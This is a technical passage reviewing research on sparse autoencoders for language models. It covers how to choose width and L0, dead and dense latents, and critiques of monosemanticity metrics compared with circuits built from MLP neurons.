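The meta-SAE's latents were also similar to those of ordinary SAEs of about the same size, which supports the view that large SAEs partly combine what smaller ones represent separately. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so its latents don't fully account for the larger SAE's latents. Even if they did, the model could still have a separate feature for Einstein, because that feature's direction could be close to those for science and fame.

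Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs don't find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down further. Small SAEs aren't complete, and the latents of large SAEs can often be broken down. Their experiments used two fairly small language models and didn't include any SAE with millions of latents. They also don't rule out that canonical units exist and that some other method could find them.

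An SAE can also have fewer working latents than its chosen width, because some latents die, meaning they stop activating during training. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their SAE with 16 million latents by starting training with the encoder equal to the transposed decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the remaining error. Without such measures, an SAE with a large expansion factor may have fewer working latents than a smaller one.

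A concept doesn't need a latent of its own, either. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, allow several latents to identify a concept by being active together. If each concept uses at most two latents, 141 latents have enough distinct combinations for 10,000 concepts. This is a lower limit on the width, because different combinations needn't fire on different inputs. The individual latents would also be highly polysemantic.

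Zhang and colleagues also show that greater width can't separate every concept. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several latents are all active has no dents or holes. If the activations for other texts lie in the middle of those for a concept, requiring several latents to be active together can't capture the whole concept without including the other texts. The result doesn't apply to sets in which any one latent is enough, such as the three base64 latents that together cover what one latent covered before.

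### What L0 sets

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Developers set it directly in SAEs that keep only the largest latents, and adjust it through the weight of the sparsity penalty in others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value and that a lower one corrupts the latents, whereas developers often treat L0 as a compromise between sparsity and accuracy, in which any sufficiently low value is acceptable.

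They tested this on artificial activations made up of known features. In the smallest experiment, five perpendicular features were each active on 40% of inputs, so an average of two were active at once. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. When they set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, the SAE moved away from it, and the latents for the other four features each took on a component of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, these latents took on a negative component of it instead.

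A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that feature B is active on 40% of all inputs but on 70% of those with feature A, and that the SAE can activate only its latent for A. The SAE's constant offset supplies B's average of 0.4. On inputs with A, B's average is 0.7, so the latent for A minimizes the error in B's direction by adding another 0.3. This reduces the expected squared error on those inputs from 0.30 to 0.21. If B were active on only 10% of inputs with A, the best addition would be −0.3.

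Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry, which could acquire a negative component of Harry Potter in this way just because the two rarely occur together. The latent would be polysemantic even if the model had a clean feature for French poetry.

In a larger experiment with 50 features, the correct L0 was 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, whereas an SAE with the correct features had an error of 4.88. Choosing the SAE with the lowest error at that L0 would have favoured the wrong features. An L0 of 18 also produced mixed latents but left many correct, while an L0 of 5 affected every latent.

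It also mattered whether training approached the correct L0 from above or below. SAEs that started with an L0 of 20 and ended at 11 learned the correct features, but those that started at 2 never fully learned them.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions, which they call c_dec. If latents mix the same features, their directions should overlap more. In the artificial data, c_dec was lowest at the correct L0.

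Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on a layer of Gemma-2-2b and a layer of Llama-3.2-1b. c_dec rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probes on the latents worked best at an L0 of about 200. They conclude that most publicly available SAEs are too sparse, since many have an L0 below 100.

The evidence for avoiding very low L0 values is stronger than the evidence for choosing an L0 of 200. For Gemma, c_dec hardly changed over a wide range of higher L0 values, which included its minimum. In another layer, c_dec was lowest at an L0 near 200 for one type of SAE and between 250 and 300 for another. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, so a single L0 may be too high for some latents and too low for others.

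The correct L0 may also depend on width. In the example with colours and shapes, it is 2 for the SAE with six latents and 1 for the SAE with nine, which suggests repeating the search for L0 at each width. The meta-SAE experiment is also worth repeating with different values of L0. Leask and colleagues used GPT-2 SAEs with an L0 of about 40, and some of the mixing they found could be due to too low an L0 rather than to width.

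Different uses may also call for different values of k. Gao and colleagues found that increasing k made latents harder to describe by simple token patterns. Up to a point, however, it also improved the prediction of known concepts and reduced the number of output tokens affected by removing a latent. These benefits disappeared at k = 512 in GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has only 768 dimensions.

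### Latents that are active on many tokens

Even in an SAE with a low L0, some latents are active on a large share of tokens. A developer might take them for polysemantic latents or a training failure, and change the settings to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied these latents in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, defining a latent as dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens.

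One experiment tested where dense latents come from by removing the subspace spanned by one layer's dense latents from Gemma 2 2B's activations. A new SAE trained on the remaining activations had almost no dense latents. When the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents was removed instead, dense latents appeared again. This suggests that dense latents reflect structure in the activations, because they should have appeared in both cases if the training procedure alone produced them.

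Many dense latents have a simple meaning. One latent in a late layer is active on 16% of tokens, and 99 of the 100 output tokens it affects most begin with the letter T. Other dense latents track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. A model needs such information almost everywhere, so one would expect these latents to activate often.

It is less clear whether other dense latents have a single meaning. One pair of latents distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened such latents while the model generated text and had a language model judge which of the two topics the continuation matched. The judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear with examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% with examples from other texts.

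These latents may mark the current topic, whatever it is, or they may represent an abstract property that is hard to name. Someone counting topics would call them polysemantic, but would have to read the texts to identify the topics. Activation density wouldn't be enough, because it would be much the same if the latents tracked position in a paragraph.

Dense latents affect the choice of both sparsity and width. L0 is the sum of the activation densities of all latents, so 50 latents that are each active on 30% of tokens add 15 to L0. If L0 is 40, all the other latents together contribute only 25 active latents per token. Dense latents also tend to form pairs that point in opposite directions, one for each sign of the same quantity. Such a pair adds two latents to the width but may represent only one feature.

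### A procedure for choosing

The following procedure combines these findings. Some of its steps have experimental support, but the sequence as a whole is an inference.

1. Compare the layers. Train one SAE of moderate size on each, with the same settings and with activations scaled to the same average size, and calculate effective features per neuron. Bereska and colleagues showed that this measure ranks small artificial networks well. Expecting a layer with a higher value to need a wider SAE is an inference, and the value doesn't give the width.
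2. Find a range for L0. Train SAEs of one width with L0 at, say, 50, 100, 200 and 400, and discard those at which c_dec has risen sharply. Among the rest, prefer the ones whose latents best predict known concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this approach on artificial data and three layers of two language models.
3. Train several widths, for example at intervals of a factor of four, and repeat the search for L0 at each. Exclude dead latents and check how many of the others are novel compared with the next smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues tested this comparison on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.
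4. Look for a width beyond which the number of effective features, F, stops growing. Bereska and colleagues saw such a plateau in a tiny network when the sparsity penalty was strong enough. Using it to choose a width for a language model is an inference.
5. Choose among the remaining SAEs by testing them on the intended task. Leask and colleagues recommend this, but don't say which width suits which task.

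An invented set of results shows how steps 3 and 4 can point to different widths:

| Latents | Active at least once | Novel latents | Effective features (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4,000 | | 1,900 |
| 16,384 | 15,500 | 7,000 | 4,300 |
| 65,536 | 58,000 | 11,600 | 5,100 |
| 262,144 | 170,000 | 10,200 | 5,300 |

F has almost levelled off at 65,536 latents, so that width would be reasonable for an overview of what the layer represents most of the time. But the largest SAE still adds 10,200 novel latents. They hardly change F because it gives little weight to rare latents, but some of them may well represent rare concepts.

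Someone looking for a rare but dangerous topic should therefore keep increasing the width until a latent for that topic appears, even if F has stopped growing. If SAEs learn features roughly in order of frequency, the rarest concept of interest is a better guide to width than the average number of concepts per neuron. If no latent for the topic appears at any width that is feasible to train, the SAE's latents may represent other features instead, and a probe trained on labelled examples would test for the topic more directly.

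For monitoring a known concept, the best width is the one whose main latent misses the fewest labelled examples. This may well be a smaller width if larger SAEs split or absorb the concept. One should also check which other latents fire on the missed examples. For steering a model by changing individual latents, a high enough L0 is probably more important than width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that mixed latents explain many disappointing steering results, because strengthening one pushes the model towards several features at once, including combinations that never occur in real text.

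## Testing whether a trained autoencoder encodes fewer concepts per unit

Developers usually train an SAE because they expect its latents to encode fewer concepts each than the units whose activations it reconstructs. They can test this by applying the same measure to the latents and to those units, using the same texts.

The result depends on which original units the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is compared with. We should expect the coordinates of the residual stream to mix features, so it is easier for an SAE to improve on them than on an MLP layer's hidden neurons, which may already be fairly selective.

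The measure also has to treat both kinds of unit alike. This is difficult because almost all latents are exactly zero on a given token, while residual stream components almost never are.

### Separating known classes

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared SAE latents with components of the residual stream, which they call neurons. They used Gemma-2-2B with SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with an SAE from Llama Scope, a similar collection. Their concepts were the classes of five labelled datasets: 4 parts of speech, 7 types of named entity, 4 news topics, 6 emotions and the 14 classes of DBpedia.

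The first measure was the share of the 80 most active units for each class that all classes had in common. For parts of speech in Gemma, this share fell from about 38% for the original components to about 18% for a sparse autoencoder with 16,000 latents. The share ignores how strongly a unit responds to each class, so a second measure compared whole distributions of activations.

Let f₁ to f_k be the distributions of a unit's activation on the k classes, and M their average. With H for entropy in bits, the unit's separability score is

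JSD = H(M) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(fᵢ)

score = √(JSD / log₂ k)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The score is 0 if the unit has the same distribution on every class and 1 if no two distributions overlap. Fereidouni and colleagues average the score over all units and take a higher average to mean less polysemanticity.

That interpretation is doubtful, as a few idealised units on the four news topics show:

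| Activation of the unit | Score |
|---|---|
| Same on all four topics | 0 |
| High on sports, low on the other three | 0.64 |
| High on sports and business, low on the other two | 0.71 |
| A separate range for each topic | 1 |

The unit that responds to two topics scores higher than the one that responds only to sports, because its activation gives more information about the topic. The score measures how well a unit tells the classes apart, and a unit that encodes all of them can do this perfectly.

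One exception to the formula favours SAEs. Fereidouni and colleagues set a unit's score to 1 if all its activations, presumably meaning nonzero ones, belong to a single class. A latent that is exactly zero on everything but sports then gets 1, while a residual component that is only close to zero on those other texts gets 0.64. A latent that fires on only one text in the dataset also gets 1.

This exception could account for much of the difference between latents and original units. Suppose 40% of latents fire on only one class, and so score 1, while the others average 0.40. The SAE's average would be 0.64, even if the original units also averaged 0.40. Ruling this out requires knowing what share of the latents got their score from the exception.

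The table shows the reported averages:

| Units | Parts of speech | News | Emotions | DBpedia | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, residual stream | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Gemma, 16,000 latents, L0 of 285 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Gemma, 16,000 latents, L0 of 116 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemma, 65,000 latents, L0 of 197 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
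| Gemma, 65,000 latents, L0 of 93 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek, residual stream | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek, SAE latents | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Every SAE scored higher than the original components, and the sparser SAE scored higher at each width. We would expect this if sparse latents separate concepts better, but also if sparser SAEs simply have more latents that fire on a single class.

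The pattern was less regular in the 2025 preprint by Fereidouni and colleagues. Two of its datasets were IMDB and SST-2, both collections of positive and negative film reviews. On SST-2, the score fell from 0.39 to 0.22 when the width increased from 16,000 to 65,000 latents, and the original components scored 0.18. Greater sparsity also lowered the score in some cases. On SST-2, the score dropped by 18% when L0 fell from 116 to 55. The published version replaces these two datasets with parts of speech and named entities.

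### Removing one concept from the model

If latents encode fewer concepts, changing them to suppress one concept should do less harm to others. Fereidouni and colleagues tested this by intervening at the end of the last layer, on the token from which the model predicts the class. Their own method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), estimates how likely it is that an activation x came from the target class:

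π(x) = f_target(x) / Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

It then multiplies the activation by 1 − π(x), unless x lies more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean for the target class. An activation that only the target class produces becomes almost zero, while one that all four news topics produce equally often shrinks by a quarter.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on the target class and, on average, on the other classes. The Gemma SAE has 65,000 latents and an L0 of 93.

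| Model and dataset | Target, residual stream | Others, residual stream | Target, SAE | Others, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, news | 35.6 | 0.8 | 62.4 | 2.2 |
| Gemma, DBpedia | 12.6 | 1.3 | 41.1 | 1.2 |
| Gemma, named entities | 9.2 | 1.2 | 54.1 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek, news | 19.3 | 0.9 | 50.7 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek, DBpedia | 16.0 | 0.5 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek, named entities | 9.5 | 0.7 | 58.1 | 1.4 |

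On the original components, APP did little damage to other classes but removed much less of the target. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the SAE is more selective, since a stronger intervention on the original components might have removed as much of the target without damaging other classes.

On the DBpedia classes tested, SAE latents seem to allow more selective removal than Gemma's own components. Setting the components to zero within the target class's usual range of activation reduced accuracy by 35.7 points on the target and 18.9 on the other classes. Using APP on the SAE reduced accuracy slightly more on the target, but by only 1.2 points on the other classes.

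Some latents in this SAE are still shared between parts of speech. When Fereidouni and colleagues zeroed the latents most active for one part of speech, accuracy fell by 67.6 points on that part of speech and by just as much on the others.

The damage to general language ability also differed greatly between the two models. In Gemma, APP raised perplexity by 0.08 to 0.34 with this SAE and by 0.08 to 0.57 without it. In DeepSeek, it raised perplexity by 1.3 to 7.1 with the SAE, but by less than 0.3 without it. On emotions, DeepSeek's SAE also did not improve removal of the target, where the loss was 9.8 points with the SAE and 10.6 without it.

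Fereidouni and colleagues report that separability predicts how selectively a concept can be removed, with a correlation of 0.77 for methods that only dampen activations. But this correlation is calculated across both SAEs and original components, and the SAEs tend to have higher separability and more selective removal. Among the four Gemma SAEs, the relation is much weaker. On news and on parts of speech, the SAE with the lowest separability had the largest gap between the losses on target and other classes under APP. The rankings by separability and by this gap agreed only on DBpedia. Separability is therefore of little use for choosing between SAEs.

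### Similar labels that fit badly

Known classes cover only a small part of what a unit may encode. PRISM instead writes five labels per unit from the texts that activate it, and Kopf and colleagues also applied it to SAE latents. In every layer tested, labels for the same unit were more similar to each other for Gemma Scope latents than for any other type of unit, so these latents were the least polysemantic by this measure.

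Yet the latents' labels identified activating texts poorly. For the best of the five labels, the probability (AUC) that a text containing the concept activated the unit more than an unrelated text was 0.85 for GPT-2 XL neurons, but only 0.54 for Gemma Scope latents and 0.57 for latents from an SAE for GPT-2 small. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons gave more reliable interpretations than latents.

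The two results are compatible because label similarity compares the labels only with each other, while AUC compares them with the unit's activations. Suppose a latent fires on the word "until" and its five labels are deadlines, durations, schedules, opening hours and waiting times. These labels are very similar, so the latent looks monosemantic. But if Gemini writes ten texts about durations and only one contains "until", the AUC for the durations label will be barely above chance. A GPT-2 XL neuron might have five unrelated labels, one of which describes its most common behaviour well. Its label similarity would be low, but its best label would have a high AUC.

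Taking the best of five labels also favours units with diverse labels, since five different guesses are more likely to include a good one than five versions of the same guess. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best label scores 0.20 higher than the average, while for the two sets of latents the differences are only 0.06 and 0.11.

Other comparisons in the same experiment show hardly any advantage for neurons. PRISM labels averaged 0.52 for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 0.51 for GPT-2 small latents. A competing method that writes one description per unit scored 0.55 for the Llama neurons, 0.57 for GPT-2 small latents and 0.58 for Gemma Scope latents. Most of the apparent advantage of neurons therefore comes from GPT-2 XL.

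The average label for Gemma Scope latents scored 0.43, which is worse than chance. The treatment of ties may explain this. The formula that Kopf and colleagues print counts a pair of texts only if the text with the concept has the higher activation, so two texts on which a latent is silent count against the label. If a latent is silent on a share q of all texts, a useless label gets

(1 − q²)/2

which is 0.43 for q = 0.37. Counting each tie as half would raise this to 0.5. An adjustment of this size would not close the gap between 0.54 and 0.85.

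Kopf and colleagues tested neurons and latents from different models, and the neurons came from MLP layers while the latents came from the residual stream, so none of this is a controlled comparison. It would be fairer to train an SAE on the hidden neurons of one GPT-2 XL layer and then label both the neurons and the latents.

### Why latents with fewer concepts cost more

Even a perfect measure might not show that better SAEs have purer latents. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, argue that monosemantic latents generally come at the expense of sparsity or reconstruction. They describe an SAE by three numbers. The rate R is the average number of active latents, or L0, and the distortion D is the mean squared error. Polysemanticity is

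P = (1/m) Σᵢ (1 − maxₗ cos²(dᵢ, vₗ))

where d₁ to d_m are the directions of the latents and the vₗ are the true directions of the concepts. A latent that points exactly along one concept contributes 0, and one that points halfway between two perpendicular concepts contributes ½.

Their most general theorem is that lowering the limit on P can never improve the best achievable R for a given D, or the best achievable D for a given R. The proof is that a stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from. The theorem doesn't show that R or D gets worse, which depends on the data.

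Suppose, for example, that three concepts A, B and C are perpendicular, and that each has strength 1 whenever it is active. A is active on 8% of tokens, B on 10% and C on 15%, and A and B are active together on 7%.

| Latents in the SAE | Error (D) | Active latents (R) | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A and B together, C | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

With only two latents, the best monosemantic SAE leaves out A, so each occurrence of A adds 1 to the squared error. Replacing the latent for B with one that fires when A and B occur together halves the error and uses fewer active latents. A monosemantic SAE can only match that error by representing all three concepts, which raises R from 0.22 to 0.33.

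In this simplified setting, every monosemantic SAE satisfies

D + R = average number of active concepts

which is 0.33 here, provided that it activates a latent only when its concept is present. A latent that combines concepts can bring the sum below this value, 0.26 in the example. Adding width alone doesn't remove the incentive, because a wider SAE can spend its extra latents on combinations such as "blue square".

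When an SAE has two latents for three concepts and can activate both, the joint latent for A and B gives a lower error than a latent for B alone if B occurs more often with A than without it. Mencattini and colleagues stress that this condition concerns joint occurrence, not correlation. Two independent concepts that are each active on 60% of tokens would satisfy it. The distinction matters much less for rare concepts. If A is active on 1% of tokens, the condition requires A to be more than 50 times as common alongside B as it is overall, which is a very strong correlation.

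Mencattini and colleagues infer that reducing polysemanticity without losing sparsity or accuracy requires changing the training data, not just the architecture or training method. This follows if the SAE is already optimal, but SAEs in practice may not be. Their exact results also assume that concepts are perpendicular and either present or absent, and that latents output whole concepts.

A less restricted experiment used 20 concepts in a six-dimensional space. The SAEs had one to eight active latents and were trained with polysemanticity penalties of varying strength. Stricter limits on P again came with higher error or more active latents.

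### Checking the metrics against the trade-off

In a language model nobody knows the vₗ, so P can't be calculated and researchers rely on other metrics. Mencattini and colleagues propose to test these metrics using the trade-off. They take every pair of SAEs in which one is at least as low as the other on both L0 and error, and lower on at least one. They argue that a valid metric should not rate that SAE as less polysemantic than the other. The violation rate V is the share of pairs in which a metric does this. V should be 0, and would be about ½ for a random metric.

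A second test ranks all SAEs by L0 and by error, adds the two ranks, and correlates the sum with the metric. It reverses the sign so that +1 means perfect agreement with the trade-off.

They applied both tests to nine metrics from SAEBench, a benchmark suite for SAEs. They used existing results for SAEs trained on Gemma activations, some with a sparsity penalty (ReLU) and some without one (TopK). The table shows five of the nine metrics.

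| Metric | V, TopK | Correlation, TopK | V, ReLU | Correlation, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of automatic explanations | 0.89 | −0.68 | 0.99 | −0.63 |
| Unlearning | 0.76 | −0.54 | 0.79 | −0.43 |
| Feature absorption | 0.48 | +0.18 | 0.77 | −0.23 |
| Feature splitting | 0.44 | +0.21 | 0.41 | −0.11 |
| Sparse probing | 0.35 | +0.19 | 0.71 | −0.30 |

No metric clearly passes the test. Sparse probing and feature splitting agree weakly with the trade-off on TopK SAEs, but on ReLU SAEs all nine correlations are negative. The metric based on automatic explanations, which takes the most compute because it uses a language model to judge the latents, does worst.

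These results are a reason to distrust the metrics, but the test has a flaw. The theorem is about the best possible SAE within given limits, not about how any two trained SAEs should compare. If one SAE trains properly and another stops too early, the second may have a higher L0, a higher error and more mixed latents. A perfect measure of polysemanticity would correctly score the second SAE as more polysemantic, and the test would count that as a violation.

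The same problem arises if the SAEs differ in width. In Fereidouni and colleagues' experiments, the Gemma SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 93 had higher separability on all five datasets than the one with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 116. If the wider SAE also has the lower error, this pair would count against the separability score. But more latents can improve sparsity, error and separability together, so the result would not be evidence that the score is wrong. The test is more informative for well-trained SAEs of the same type and width.

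Passing the test would not prove much either, because the proof doesn't depend on how P is defined, so the trade-off holds for any property one might limit. Mencattini and colleagues describe the test as necessary but not sufficient. They didn't apply it to the separability score or to PRISM.

### A score without labels

The separability score needs labelled classes, and PRISM needs an embedding model to compare labels. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) proposes the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, which needs neither. By this measure, a latent is monosemantic if the inputs that activate it also activate many of the same other latents.

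A latent counts as active on an input if its value exceeds its average on the training data. Each latent's score is the average overlap across up to 1,000 sampled pairs of inputs that activate it. The overlap of two inputs is the number of latents active on both, divided by the number active on at least one. For example, if one input activates latents 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other activates 1, 2, 3 and 7, the overlap is 3/5.

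Filus and Pokuciński tested the score on SAEs for three image models. They compared it with an older score that uses an embedding model to measure the similarity of the images that activate a latent. For DINOv3, the correlation between the two scores exceeded 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs. The correlation varied more for CLIP, whose embeddings are similar even for unrelated images, with an average cosine similarity of 0.52 compared with 0.07 for DINOv3. In one example, the new score correctly ranked a latent that fired on animals, textures, boats and food below one that fired on islands and musical instruments, while the older score reversed the order.

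For language models, the score would first have to distinguish a latent that encodes several concepts from one that encodes a single broad concept. Suppose a latent encodes two equally common concepts, and the average overlap is 0.40 between texts on the same concept and 0.05 between texts on different ones. Half of the pairs are of each kind, so the score is about 0.23. A latent for French could easily get the same score, because French texts on cooking and on law activate few of the same latents. Testing the score on artificial activations made from known features would show how often this happens.

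Feature splitting could also lower the score. If a wider SAE replaces one latent for dates with separate latents for years and months, two texts that contain dates may no longer share a date latent. The scores of all other latents that fire on these texts then fall, although none of them encodes more concepts.

Comparing latents with original neurons is harder still. If a layer's activations are roughly symmetric around their average, about half of its neurons count as active on any input. For two unrelated inputs, about a quarter of the neurons are then active on both and three quarters on at least one, so the overlap is about ⅓ by chance. Some of the latents in Filus and Pokuciński's examples score 0.12 or less. A fair comparison would have to subtract the score that random pairs of inputs produce for each type of unit.

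### Explaining behaviour with the original neurons

A researcher may not need units with fewer concepts to explain a particular behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that account for a model's behaviour on a task. If features extend over many neurons, a circuit of neurons should be much larger than a circuit of latents.

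The task was subject-verb agreement. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has". Arora and colleagues ranked units by their estimated effect on this preference, using 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. They kept the units with the largest effects, called the circuit, and set all others to their average activation. Faithfulness is the share of the original preference that remains, after subtracting what is left when every unit is at its average. They also tested the reverse, setting only the circuit's units to their averages, which should destroy the preference.

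About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour, and both tests gave nearly perfect results with about 200, or 0.04% of the model's almost 460,000 MLP neurons. Circuits built from SAE latents were no smaller at the same faithfulness. Experiments with two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

Earlier studies found that neurons did much worse than SAE latents, and Arora and colleagues give two reasons. First, those studies compared SAEs with the coordinates of the MLP's output, which has no privileged basis. Using the hidden neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the result depends on how units are ranked. With the older method, integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than latents, but the gap closed with RelP, which traces effects back through a version of the model whose nonlinear steps are replaced with linear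 ones.

This also affects how to read the separability scores, because Fereidouni and colleagues compared SAEs with coordinates of the residual stream. Their results may therefore overstate the advantage an SAE would have over MLP neurons. Measuring the separability of those neurons would show whether they do, and by how much.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a substantial effect. The 23 they picked out for their meaningful descriptions fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer when strengthened or weakened.

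They then scaled a single neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 such questions. In most cases, this changed the answer from the capital to the state.

### Can polysemantic neurons serve as units of analysis?

Finding a small circuit doesn't show that each of its neurons encodes only one concept. Suppose a neuron in a circuit for subject-verb agreement responds to plural subjects, Korean and chess notation. If the test sentences contain no Korean or chess notation, the neuron will behave as if it encoded only plural subjects. When the texts cover only one task, a neuron's other concepts rarely matter, so a researcher can analyse its role in that task without knowing how many concepts it encodes.

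Testing a neuron on a narrow sample of text is not enough when the conclusion has to hold for other texts. Suppose a neuron responds to plural subjects, Korean text and chess games. Suppressing it to change how a deployed model handles plural subjects could also affect how the model handles Korean. Someone who monitors it for plural subjects would get false alarms from chess games. One should test a neuron on a broad sample of text before using it for either purpose.

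Neuron descriptions are also still a weak point. In the Dallas example, Arora and colleagues selected 23 of 257 neurons by hand because their descriptions made sense, so the result doesn't show that the other 234 are interpretable. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and suggest grouping neurons and improving the automatic descriptions.

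### When to train an SAE

The hidden neurons are a sensible starting point for explaining one behaviour on a defined set of inputs. They need no additional training and introduce no reconstruction error that might hide part of the computation. Arora and colleagues recommend exhausting this option first and argue that developers of new dictionary methods should always compare them with MLP neurons.

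An SAE is easier to justify for the residual stream, whose coordinates are poor units. It is also more useful when researchers don't know which concepts to look for. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script, a concept they would have missed by inspecting single neurons.

For a known concept with labelled examples, training a probe takes less compute than training an SAE, and Arora and colleagues cite work in which supervised methods often did better. For removing a known concept, the Gemma results favour combining an SAE with selective dampening of activations. The DeepSeek results show why one should measure perplexity on ordinary text before relying on this combination.

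When a layer already has an SAE, it takes little effort to run the intended task with both the SAE's latents and the layer's hidden neurons. If the latents don't do better, a higher monosemanticity score is not a good reason to prefer them.
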